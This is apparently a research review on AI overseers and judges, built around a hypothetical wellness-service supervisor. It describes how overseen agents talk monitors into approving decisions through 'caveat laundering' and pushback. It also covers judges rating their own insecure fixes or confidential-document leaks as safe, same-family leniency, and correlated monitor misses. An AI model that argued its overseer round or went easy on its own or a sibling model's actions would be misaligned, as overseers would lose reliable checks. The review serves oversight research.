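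All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points above control | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
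| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their results improved by one point, which could be chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI model gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 7 pence more.

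Speed and length seem to explain much of the AI's lead. The models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The models lost their lead when the researchers held them to roughly the debaters' pace and length. An overseer's warning is usually short, so this restricted condition is probably the better guide to its influence. The result lends some support to limits on how much an overseer may write, although the restricted models were still about as persuasive as the coached debaters.

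By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This fading only partly reduces the concern about an AI overseer, because a user may act on a warning within minutes and a counsellor may read new warnings every day. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

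### Persuasion by argument and manipulation

A person who changes their mind after weighing a good reason has been persuaded by argument, not manipulated. Hackenburg and colleagues mainly measured the total change in attitude or donation, whether argument or manipulation caused it. They instructed their models to persuade with information, so their experiments come closer to testing persuasion by argument, but they did not isolate it.

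Some of their other results suggest that manipulation contributed to the effect. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up, so they could barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods.

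These correlations have more than one possible explanation. People who hear more claims are more likely to hear the one that matters to them, and being persuaded by it is compatible with careful reasoning. They may also treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which is not compatible with careful reasoning. The correlations are based on only 13 averages, from conditions that also differed in other ways, so they cannot show how much of the effect came from each.

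Landes and colleagues tested more directly whether the reasons given for a recommendation are what persuade people. In their third study, 663 people answered a dilemma, received a recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. The recommendation came with sensible reasons for one group, only a restatement of the dilemma for another, and absurd reasons for a third, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

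The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice looks good enough and then defer to it. They had not preregistered a prediction that absurd reasons would backfire, so that finding needs replicating. The sensible reasons may also have added little because most people already know why an extra $100 is useful. But in a 2026 experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl also found that people accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without. The same was true when the advice came from a human. They suggest that any advice offers an easy escape from a dilemma.

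Deference differs from manipulation, since people often have good grounds to follow an expert whose reasoning they cannot assess, but it makes manipulation easier for whoever controls the verdict. To discourage counsellors from referring users to free clinics, for example, the supervisor might need only to note that the referral "raises an ethical concern", without making a persuasive case against the clinics. Requiring the supervisor to give reasons would help an auditor who examines them later, but might do little to protect the counsellor who reads them.

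### Whether an AI verdict makes reviewers more accurate

None of these experiments exposed participants to an AI system that presented itself as the ethical supervisor of another AI. Participants received advice about their own imagined choices, or arguments about policy. A supervisor might have more influence than the advisers in these studies, because its operator has given it authority and the reader may never see the reply it blocked. It might have less influence over counsellors, who have professional training and would have to answer for the decision, or over users who could compare the agent's reply with the supervisor's objection. A direct test would show counsellors the same replies with and without a supervisor's flags, some of them deliberately wrong.

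The existing experiments measure agreement better than accuracy. In the moral-advice studies, the researchers chose at random which side the advice favoured, so following it could not make people more accurate on average. A real overseer's verdicts would not be random, and deferring to a good overseer could improve decisions. Suppose a counsellor working alone judges 80 of 100 replies correctly and the supervisor judges 90 correctly. A counsellor who always adopts the supervisor's verdict improves from 80 to 90, but no longer acts as a check on the supervisor because they correct none of its ten mistakes.

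Those ten mistakes may also be biased in one direction. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". A supervisor with the same bias would object too often, and counsellors who deferred to it would repeat the error.

Research on human oversight outside ethics gives mixed results on accuracy. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people missed a system's errors because they relied on its output instead of looking for themselves, and others in which people overrode correct output. Training and confidence scores helped, but not consistently. Explanations don't help reliably either. In several experiments they increased people's trust in an AI system, but people also followed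 its wrong suggestions.

In one method, the system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and a person chooses from it. This has improved accuracy on some tasks. Setting up such a list requires a set of cases with known right answers, which is hard to assemble when qualified psychiatrists disagree about the same reply.

Another option is to have people judge before they see the verdict. In Landes and colleagues' second and third studies, the advice still shifted participants' judgements after they had given an initial answer. The first study showed participants the advice before they answered, but it used a different set of dilemmas, so comparing the sizes of the shifts would not show which order protects people better. Finding out would require an experiment that assigned the order at random.

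Some indirect evidence supports letting the person judge before the AI does. In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *Algorithms as partners in crime* (2023), people who were supposed to correct a machine's bad decisions exploited them instead. The researchers tend to favour the reverse arrangement, in which the person decides and the machine corrects. However, the study concerned decisions that people could exploit, whereas a counsellor may gain nothing from a wrong flag. In Crafa and Scantamburlo's *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025), pilot sessions were held at a company, with researchers and with students. Participants wrote down the risks of an AI application before hearing anyone else's view. The sessions suggest that the procedure is workable, but they did not include an AI verdict.

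Judging first also leaves a record of what people thought before the overseer could influence them. The wellness service could have counsellors rate a random sample of replies without seeing the supervisor's verdicts, lock those ratings, and then reveal the verdicts. Any later changes to the ratings would show how often a verdict changed a counsellor's mind. Counsellors who changed their minds only towards the supervisor's view, even on replies where the service had deliberately made it display a wrong verdict, would be deferring to it rather than checking it.

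## Experiments on whether an overseen system can talk its overseer round

An overseer can be swayed, much as a counsellor can. When the wellness supervisor blocks a reply, for example, the agent may contest the verdict by pointing out a real mistake or by rewording the same facts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how often AI judges change their verdicts when challenged, and several also checked whether the changes made the judges more accurate.

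### An experiment with 150 borderline cases

A blog post from May 2026, Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?*, comes closest to this situation. The experiment used an AI "actor" (the overseen system) and an AI "auditor" (the overseer). Its 150 cases concerned procurement, exceptions to access rules, and model cards, which are documents that describe an AI model's performance and weaknesses. In each case the actor had some admissible evidence for its decision, but not enough to satisfy one requirement of the policy. Each case went through these steps:

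1. The actor submitted its decision with the supporting evidence.
2. The auditor recorded a private first verdict.
3. In most versions of the experiment, the actor then replied.
4. The auditor gave a final verdict.
5. A scorer checked whether the reply contained genuinely new admissible evidence and whether the evidence supported the final verdict.

The main measure was "persuasion-induced false compliance", meaning cases in which the auditor first objected, the actor supplied no new evidence, and the auditor still ended with "compliant" or "compliant with caveats". This happened about 12% of the time. In the 25 cases where the actor could not reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision.

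In a follow-up test, the auditor's instructions included a reminder to stay independent and accept legitimate clarification, but not to treat confidence, urgency or polish as evidence. Persuasion-induced false compliance fell to about 4%. The remaining failures all involved model cards, and were especially common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the actor could see the auditor's full reasoning. An overseer that explains its objections helps an agent correct its work, but also shows the agent what to argue against.

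These numbers are small, and nobody has peer-reviewed the study. If the true failure rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would still produce no failures about 4% of the time. The effect of the reminder is less certain. Even if each percentage came from half of the 150 cases, the reminder would have reduced failures from nine to three, which could be chance. The post does not name the models or say whether the scorer was a person, a program or another model. If it was a model, it may have been open to the same persuasion as the auditor.

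### How a missing fact becomes permission

In the post's main example, the actor is trying to certify a model for release. The model cleared the launch threshold overall but did worse on one group of cases, support for small businesses. Under the policy, such a weakness matters unless the developer has disclosed it or has an approved way to mitigate it.

The auditor was suspicious at first because the evidence was favorable but did not settle the key question. The actor conceded that the record did not prove its strongest claim, but argued that certification with explicit disclosure was still reasonable and that follow-up testing could address the weakness. The auditor then changed its verdict to compliant, although neither the model nor the evidence had changed.

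The post calls this "caveat laundering", where a missing fact becomes a caveat, which is then treated as permission. In the wellness service, for example, the supervisor could object that nothing shows a user's doctor agreed to a change of medication, then let the advice through when the agent offers to add "check with your doctor".

However, the model-card case is less clear than the post suggests. The policy accepts disclosure, so an offer to disclose comes close to satisfying it. A careful auditor could have answered "compliant once the disclosure is published", which would have made disclosure a condition of release, whereas a caveat would let the release go ahead without it.

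Judges can also disregard problems they have noticed, even when no one tries to persuade them. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. Some claims had conflicting evidence, and the judges were allowed to say so. When GPT-5.6 Terra took a side on such a claim anyway, its own list included evidence against that side in 18 of 27 cases. For Claude Sonnet 5, it was 23 of 33. Asking an overseer to write down its doubts therefore gives little protection unless something makes its verdict depend on them.

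### The same argument in conversation and side by side

How a judge receives an argument also matters. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions. They paired each model's answer with another model's different answer and reasoning. In one version, the opposing reasoning arrived as a follow-up message. In another, the model saw both answers together and chose the more accurate one. They also tried follow-ups that contained only the opposing answer.

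| How the model received the opposing answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, with reasoning | 56% | 31% |
| Follow-up, with reasoning | 66% | 45% |
| Follow-up, answer only, in formal wording | 32% | 16% |
| Follow-up, answer only, as a casual assertion | 93% | 76% |

Seven of the eight models gave way more often to the follow-up than to the side-by-side comparison, though for two of them the overall difference could be chance. GPT-4o-mini did the opposite. When models saw both answers together, they still sometimes gave way and corrected fewer of their own mistakes, but harmful changes fell more than helpful ones. The casual assertion, in effect "The answer should be C", was the most persuasive even though it gave no reasons.

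Kim and Khashabi used questions with known answers, whereas ethical questions often have none. The two formats also differed in wording, since the follow-up asked the model to weigh the new reasoning against its "prior analysis". *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of another test of this kind, warns that when two features of the prompt change between conditions, the measured gap reflects both. Part of the gap Kim and Khashabi measured may therefore come from the wording.

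### Follow-up studies in 2026

A judge that gives the same verdict every time may still change it when challenged. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot answers. The judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts when asked the same question again, and none after a neutral request to reconsider. These results make it less likely that the auditor in the blog experiment changed its mind merely because it had a second look. When a challenge argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts flipped. Claims that experts disagreed were the most effective.

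Dutta and Moharir also ran a version in which the challenge favoured an answer chosen without regard to the judge's first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts flipped, and the judges moved towards the favoured answer no more than they did after a neutral request. The challenges seem to have made the judges less sure of their verdicts without persuading them of the favoured answer. This gives operators only limited reassurance, because an agent contesting a block always argues against the verdict, as the challenges did in the 49% test.

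Newer judges have the same weakness. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), Meta researchers tested nine leading models on tasks such as deciding whether a text was toxic or a chatbot's answer was safe. Scripted pushback changed 25–71% of verdicts. A second AI model that adapted its arguments over ten turns changed 62–91%. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest judge under trivial changes to the prompt, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. The researchers had chosen borderline items, which raised the rates for scripted pushback. The adaptive model was just as effective on an ordinary sample from one dataset. People can also deceive AI judges with input crafted to do so.

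Where the right answer was known, 56–63% of the verdict changes under scripted pushback moved away from it, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. A judge that is right 70% of the time and changes its verdicts at random will also make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction, because most of the verdicts it can change are right. The percentages are therefore less bad than they look, though they do show that the pressure was not helping.

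However, an agent that defends itself may sometimes earn a harsher verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) studied language models' verdicts on everyday moral conflicts from Reddit. Many verdicts flipped when the story was told from a different point of view, but adding self-justification to the narrator's account often backfired. These narrators were telling their story for the first time, not answering an objection. In a real investigation in 2026, by contrast, AI agents that analysed other agents' records came to adopt those agents' view.

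### When reconsidering makes a judge more accurate

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when reconsidering makes a judge with two possible verdicts more accurate. Let *a* be the share of first verdicts that are right, *b* the share of wrong verdicts the judge changes, and *h* the share of right verdicts it changes. Accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so it rises only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

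For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this threshold is nine. Suppose such a judge gives 100 verdicts, then changes half of its 10 wrong ones and a tenth of its 90 right ones. It corrects 5 errors and makes 9 new ones, so it becomes less accurate even though it is five times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one.

Tang and Lin tested models on yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. The models then learned that another assistant, described as a specialist, disagreed. All five models in the main test became less accurate, by 1.9 to 16.1 points. Of four newer models on a smaller set of questions, only Claude Opus 4.8 cleared its threshold, and it hardly ever changed an answer.

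They also told the models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the specialist gave no reasons, this instruction reduced the number of right answers abandoned by three models from 171 to 76. It helped much less when the specialist gave an argument, as an overseen agent would. In that case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to wrong answers 20.2% of the time instead of 24.7%, and the other six models showed no clear improvement.

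Such instructions can also have side effects. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varied evidence and social pressure separately in tests of three small open models. Telling one model, Gemma3-12B, to resist pressure made it follow the pressure less, but its position shifted more overall because it sometimes moved in the opposite direction. An overseer that reacted this way would sometimes penalise an agent just for arguing. Adding an instruction to update on evidence made Gemma respond more strongly to evidence under pressure, but the results for the other two models were too uncertain to interpret.

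### A rule that ties a change of verdict to evidence

Strange Loop Canon proposes a stricter rule for an auditor that has objected that a fact is missing. The auditor may change its verdict to favourable only if the actor supplies admissible evidence of that fact, or the auditor explicitly withdraws the requirement and says why.

Suppose the wellness supervisor blocks advice to halve a dose of sleeping tablets because nothing shows that the user's doctor agreed. Under the rule, the agent could get the advice through by pointing to an earlier message in which the user had copied out the doctor's instructions, but not by stressing how carefully it had worded the advice.

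The post's author then objects that the rule is too strict and would require people to foresee nearly everything that might happen. A reply without new evidence may be well reasoned, and it is often unclear what counts as new, since a reply may offer a better analysis of the same facts. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same tension in legal decisions, where an AI tool should be open to compelling arguments but not too impressionable.

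The rule's wording partly answers this objection. The rule requires admissible evidence, which need not be new, so the doctor's instructions would count even though they were in the conversation all along. The scorer in the experiment applied a stricter test by looking for new evidence. An argument about whether the requirement applies is harder to handle. The agent might point out that it had only repeated the dose printed on the packet, so no doctor's approval was needed. The supervisor could accept this by withdrawing the requirement and recording why.

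But the option to withdraw a requirement is also the rule's main weakness, because an auditor that has accepted the actor's framing can withdraw a requirement as easily as approve a decision. In the model-card case, the auditor could have written that follow-up testing made disclosure unnecessary. One remedy is to let the overseer decide whether a requirement in the operator's policy applies to a case, but not let it waive a requirement that does apply.

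Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring a judge to identify a substantive error in its first verdict before changing it. The judge could still change its verdict for a sound reason, such as "I overlooked that the agent was quoting the packet", but not just because "the agent's explanation is reasonable", which identifies no error. They have not tested the idea, and a persuaded judge might invent an error. In their experiments, judges that changed their verdicts usually gave largely new justifications, which they interpret as rationalisation. This is weak evidence of rationalisation, because a judge that had changed its mind for good reasons would also need new justifications.

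Another option is to take the decision away from the judge that has been arguing. Kim and Khashabi advise presenting the disagreement as an evaluation in a new session. The wellness service could show a fresh judge the supervisor's objection and the agent's answer side by side. It could also have several models judge the reply before any argument begins and send split decisions to a counsellor. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models was the best early sign that a verdict would change under pressure.

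The instructions helped little against argued disagreement, so an operator should probably not rely on the overseer to apply the rule to itself. A separate program could hold back any verdict that changed to favourable without attached evidence or a written withdrawal. This would be one control among several, and it could not judge whether the evidence was good enough.

The rule also has a drawback, because agents contest only unfavourable verdicts, and many of those may be wrong. In the earlier example with 10 real violations a day, the supervisor raised about 8 correct flags and 40 mistaken ones. Tang and Lin's formula gives it a threshold of only 0.2 for those flags. If agents talked it out of half of each kind, it would drop 20 mistaken flags and 4 correct ones. A strict rule would keep most of the mistaken flags. The company might accept that for advice about medication, where one wrongly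 approved reply could do serious harm, but not for a sympathetic reply about exam stress.

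## Experiments on whether AI judges favour themselves, their relatives and other AI systems

The judges in those experiments changed their verdicts because somebody argued with them, but a judge can also be biased from the start by a tie to the system it judges. Suppose the wellness company builds its supervisor on the same language model as its four agents, because one contract is cheaper than two. The supervisor then reads text that its own model wrote, and applies standards that one developer trained into both the supervisor and the agents. If the company also retires any agent that collects too many flags, the supervisor's verdicts determine whether that agent stays in service. Each of these ties is a conflict of interest that can bias a verdict even if nobody intends it. Researchers have looked for all of these biases, and their results seem contradictory at first.

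### When a model rates its own work

Coding assistants often write a change to a program and are then asked, in the same conversation, whether the change is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether checking their own work in this way affects their answers. The title refers to a change in a model's verdict on the same action when the action appears as its own.

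A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, some belonging to the user and some to the model. The researchers placed the action in different turns:

- In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation, like a document that somebody had handed over for review.
- In the previous-turn version, it appeared as the model's own earlier output, and the user then asked for a rating.
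- In the same-turn version, the model produced the action and rated it within one reply.

The experiments also varied the true source of the action, which was either the model itself, another model or a person. They included ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The experiment with the clearest right answers used bugs in real software. Models wrote fixes and rated them, and the software's own tests showed which fixes worked. In a new conversation, the models rated a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one 99% of the time. That fell to 92% in the previous-turn version and 89% in the same-turn version. Ratings rose more for broken fixes than for working ones, so they became less informative as well as more generous.

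For a security test, the researchers planted code comments, disguised as notes from the maintainer, with requests for insecure shortcuts. They kept only the fixes that followed these notes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a fix when the fix was presented as its own. In a simulated office where a model handled company email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, with higher risk ratings for the model's own actions, were 5 to 10 times less common.

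Telling a model who had written a fix made little difference to its ratings. In new conversations, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody. The bias came mostly from the fix's place in the conversation. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias.

Developers often miss this problem because they test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. When the fixes came from a different model, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones 99% of the time, even in the formats that had caused the problem. Suppose the wellness company has each agent rate the risk of its own replies before sending them. It tests this on 500 replies from last year's model, finds that nearly all the harmful ones score above 6 out of 10, and tells the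 agent to hold back anything above 6. Once deployed, the agent rates replies it has just written, gives a 5 to a harmful one that deserved an 8, and sends it. To catch this beforehand, the company would have to test each agent on its own replies, in the format it will use when deployed.

Khullar and colleagues point to a fairly easy remedy, which is to copy the transcript and the action into a new conversation and ask for the verdict there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse what the model has already computed. A separate supervisor that reads transcripts works this way by default, even if it runs on the same model as the agents.

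The tasks were short and the researchers had few cases of serious, spontaneous misbehaviour to study, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown. The effect also varied by subject. Ratings shifted on 200 invented situations involving phishing, scams and the like, even though the judging model had not generated the actions. The effect was weaker and less consistent on essays about ethics from outside sources. But when models wrote stories in response to moral dilemmas from Reddit and then rated how harmful the stories were, they again tended to be most lenient towards their own.

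AI judges can show these biases without planning to. Researchers who worry about deceptive AI have suggested that copies of a model might knowingly cover for each other, but Khullar and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A lenient verdict is therefore weak evidence of collusion, and showing that a model isn't scheming doesn't establish that it can judge itself fairly.

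### Hiding who wrote the answer

Starting a new conversation does not fully hide who wrote a text, because a model can often recognise its own style. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) disguised authorship to try to reduce self-preference, which is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others.

The models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. A judge then saw two answers, one right and one wrong, and picked the one it thought was better. Each judge decided twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and the researchers dropped any decision that changed. They were most interested in cases where the judge had written the wrong answer, and there, judges that identified an answer as their own also tended to choose it, with a correlation of 0.63.

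To disguise the judge's own answer, another model replaced only two words in it with synonyms. All five judges in the main experiment then chose their own wrong answer less often. The researchers published exact figures for four more judges.

| Judge | Right choices when its own answer was wrong, before and after the swap | Recognised its own answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
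| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Mahbub and Feng tested whether the swaps had worked by making the answers worse. They showed the same altered answers to judges that had written neither answer, and those judges changed their choices much less. Thirty hired annotators compared 500 pairs and saw no difference in quality between the original and altered versions.

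Recognition is probably not the whole explanation, though. Mistral-Small improved the most, yet it had hardly ever recognised its own answers. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traces self-preference to familiarity, because judges give higher scores to text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it. Swapping two words would reduce that advantage even for a judge that could not identify the author.

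Mahbub and Feng tried a more thorough disguise, in which the judge rewrote its competitor's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. Once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer whose content it agreed with, which was usually its own. Disguising the style can't remove this effect, which the researchers call "shared belief". Style also matters. In another test, the three stronger judges became more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it was paired with an explanation that the judge itself had written.

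Even a judge with no self-preference would score badly in the table, because the researchers selected cases in which the judge had already answered the question wrongly. Anyone who misreads a passage will tend to prefer the answer based on that misreading, whoever wrote it. When the researchers also included cases where the judge's own answer was right, word swaps made six of nine judges more accurate and three less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell the most.

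This remedy would be harder to use with an ethics overseer. Swapping in two synonyms does not change the correct answer to a question about a story, but in a reply to a distressed user, the overseer may have to judge the very choice between "you should" and "you could". Changing the wording also would not expose a mistaken belief that the overseer shares with the agents, for instance that a few nights without sleep do no harm.

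### Judges from the same developer

A company can easily stop a model from judging itself, but it may still choose a judge from the same model line. Such a judge may show same-family leniency, which means giving milder verdicts to models from its own developer or model line. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) estimated this leniency in *CAREBench*, using verdicts similar to those of an ethics overseer. Their benchmark has 500 prompts in which a child is at risk, either as the user or as someone's target. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether each chatbot's reply was acceptable.

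Comparing raw flag rates would mislead, because some judges are stricter than others and some chatbots really do behave worse. The researchers therefore fitted a regression to 7,489 individual judgements:

log-odds of a flag = constant + strictness of the judge + tendency of the responding model + β × (1 if judge and model share a family, otherwise 0)

They estimated β at −0.350, which multiplies the odds of a flag by about 0.70. A judge that would otherwise flag 30% of a model's replies flags about 23% when the model is a relative.

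The regression covered replies from the three judges and two other models, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K2. The only same-family pairs were therefore models judging their own replies, so the same-family estimate cannot separate self-preference from leniency towards other models in the family.

It also can't separate favouritism from shared standards. GPT-5.4 often refused a harmful request and then offered a "safe alternative" that followed much of the original plan. A judge that learned from the same developer to treat such offers as good practice could approve them without recognising the author. The regression leaves out human verdicts, so it doesn't show whether judges were too mild on their own model or too strict on the others. Parents labelled 1,021 of the replies, which would allow a partial check.

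Krishna-Kumar and colleagues found that the leniency did not substantially change how the models compared. The differences between models were large, with the full panel faulting 58.0% of GPT-5.4's replies and 7.0% of Claude Opus 4.6's. Opus had 70% of the weight in that panel, which raises a concern about bias because Claude models came out best. However, the researchers had chosen the weights to match human labels, and Opus still had a relatively low failure rate when they removed it from the panel.

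In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), language models write test questions, answer them and judge each other. When Apartsin and Aperstein excluded every judge from the same vendor as the model under test, scores moved by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no ranking changed.

This test is weaker than it sounds because the three judges had given identical labels on the science questions, so removing one could not change anything. On the questions about drug interactions, the three models under test scored 0.770, 0.682 and 0.497, too far apart for a small bias to reorder them. The researchers also estimated directly how much more an OpenAI judge favoured an OpenAI model than the other judges did. The estimate was +0.04 in clinical reasoning and −0.04 in both law and drug interactions, with 40 questions in each field. In a panel of three, a bias of 0.04 in one judge moves the average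 by only about 0.013. That is too small to matter in most comparisons, but the two best models in clinical reasoning were 0.009 apart.

Stable rankings also give limited reassurance about an overseer, because it has to pass or block one reply at a time. The imaginary supervisor misses 17% of violations. If that figure came from tests on unrelated models, and CAREBench's estimate applied evenly to the company's own agents, the miss rate would rise to about 23%. On a day with 100 violations, five or six more would reach users, even if the ranking of the four agents stayed the same.

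### A taste that models from different developers share

In a different experiment, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by one of the five models. Žatuchin (2026) reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and found almost no sign that each model particularly favoured its own text.

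For products, models chose their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. The difference, 1.3 points, is the own-model premium. It was −1.0 for papers, +5.4 for films and +1.9 overall. Žatuchin then recalculated the premium under all 120 possible labellings of the judges, most of which made "own text" mean another model's. Seventeen of them produced an overall premium at least as large as the real one, so chance could easily explain it. The data would very probably have revealed a premium of 5 points, but they provide little evidence on whether there is one below about 3.

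GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were the only two models that shared a developer. They judged each other's text slightly less favourably than their general habits predicted, but one pair is too few to test whether models are lenient towards others in their family.

The models did share a strong preference for AI-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The human figure reflects people's taste in product descriptions, so it is not a correct answer against which to judge the models. Excluding a judge's relatives would not remove this preference, because unrelated models share it. In the wellness service, a supervisor from any developer might rate an agent's polished reply above a counsellor's plainer one, though whether it would do so when judging ethics is untested.

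All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Žatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says the answer is relevant to its business. The data are public, however, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

### How these results fit together

The studies asked different questions and removed different explanations.

| Study | Comparison | What the design holds constant | Result |
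|---|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | An action shown as the model's own or as a document to review | The action and the judge | Milder verdicts on the model's own actions |
| Mahbub and Feng | Choices before and after two words change in the judge's answer | The meaning of the answer | Self-preference falls but persists |
| Krishna-Kumar and colleagues | Flags on a judge's own model and on other models | Each judge's strictness and each model's overall behaviour | About 30% lower odds of a flag |
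| Apartsin and Aperstein | Panel scores with and without judges from the same vendor | The replies | Shifts of at most 0.016 |
| Žatuchin | Preference for a model's own text and for other models' text | Each text's general appeal and each judge's general taste for AI text | +1.9 points, possibly chance |

Only Khullar and colleagues placed the action in the judge's own turn, and they found the largest shifts there. The other experiments gave the judge text to review, so small effects in those experiments would not contradict that result.

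The task probably explains part of the difference between the CAREBench and product results. Developers differ in how they train their models on what counts as a safe reply to a child, so a judge and its own model are likely to agree on that for reasons unrelated to authorship. Developers have much less reason to train a model to prefer one description of a toaster over another. Žatuchin found a similar contrast in another experiment, in which models used background passages that they or other models had written. The own-model premium was 0.148, and the passages also repeated what each model already took to be true. That result is only just statistically significant, but it fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that agreement can produce self-preference when style does not.

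Part of the difference may also be statistical. The CAREBench regression gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹, apparently treating each judgement as independent, although only 3 of its 15 pairings of judge and model are same-family. When Žatuchin analysed individual choices this way, the own-model premium also looked highly significant, but it no longer did once he allowed for pairings to vary for other reasons. If CAREBench's pairings varied as much as his, its estimate would be about 3 standard errors from zero instead of 6. That would still be decent evidence of leniency, but much weaker than the p-value suggests.

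Žatuchin's review of other work suggests that the favouritism is real but uneven. He cites two 2026 studies in which judges never scored their own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges raised the scores of related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Philipp and colleagues found increases of 6.6 and 11.5 points in two model lines. But a third study, by Yang and colleagues, tested 20 judges on pairs of equally good answers and found that eight favoured their own answer and nine favoured the other. An operator therefore can't rely on a standard correction and would have to measure the bias of its own judge.

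### When two judges miss the same violations

Two judges can be fair to each other's developers and still make the same mistakes. Mahbub and Feng's "shared belief" is one way this can happen, since a judge that holds the same false belief as the agent will miss the agent's mistake. Goel and colleagues state the general concern in the title of their 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

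A short calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose two judges each miss a share *m* of violations, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. Correlation compares how often both miss with how often both would miss by coincidence, *m*², and divides the difference by the variance of a single judge's misses, *m*(1 − *m*). Rearranging gives:

share that both miss = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

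If two judges each miss 10% of violations and their misses are unrelated, 1% of violations get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, this rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, it is 10%, because the second judge catches nothing that the first missed.

The second judge therefore catches a share (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*) of the violations the first one missed. In the earlier chain of overseers, the second was assumed to catch 80% of the first one's misses. If each judge misses 17% of violations, that requires a correlation of only about 0.04. With a correlation of 0.5, about 10 violations in 100 would get past both judges, instead of 3.

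A large panel also needs its judges to err independently. Apartsin and Aperstein weighted each judge by its agreement with the others, which reduces the influence of a broken judge without requiring any right answers. When they added six judges that gave random scores to a panel of four competent ones, the weighted result barely got worse, because the random scores did not agree with each other or with the competent judges' scores. They then added judges that all made the same systematic error. With five of these and four competent judges, the method treated the error as the consensus and reversed the ranking of the models under test.

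The researchers expect judges from different developers to make independent errors, but their data give some reason to doubt this. On the science questions, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matched the answer key closely but imperfectly. All three gave identical labels, so they departed from the key on the same answers. Some of those departures may be due to faults in the key, which accepted only exact matches. The researchers interpret the identical labels as capable judges independently reaching the truth, but shared errors would also produce identical labels.

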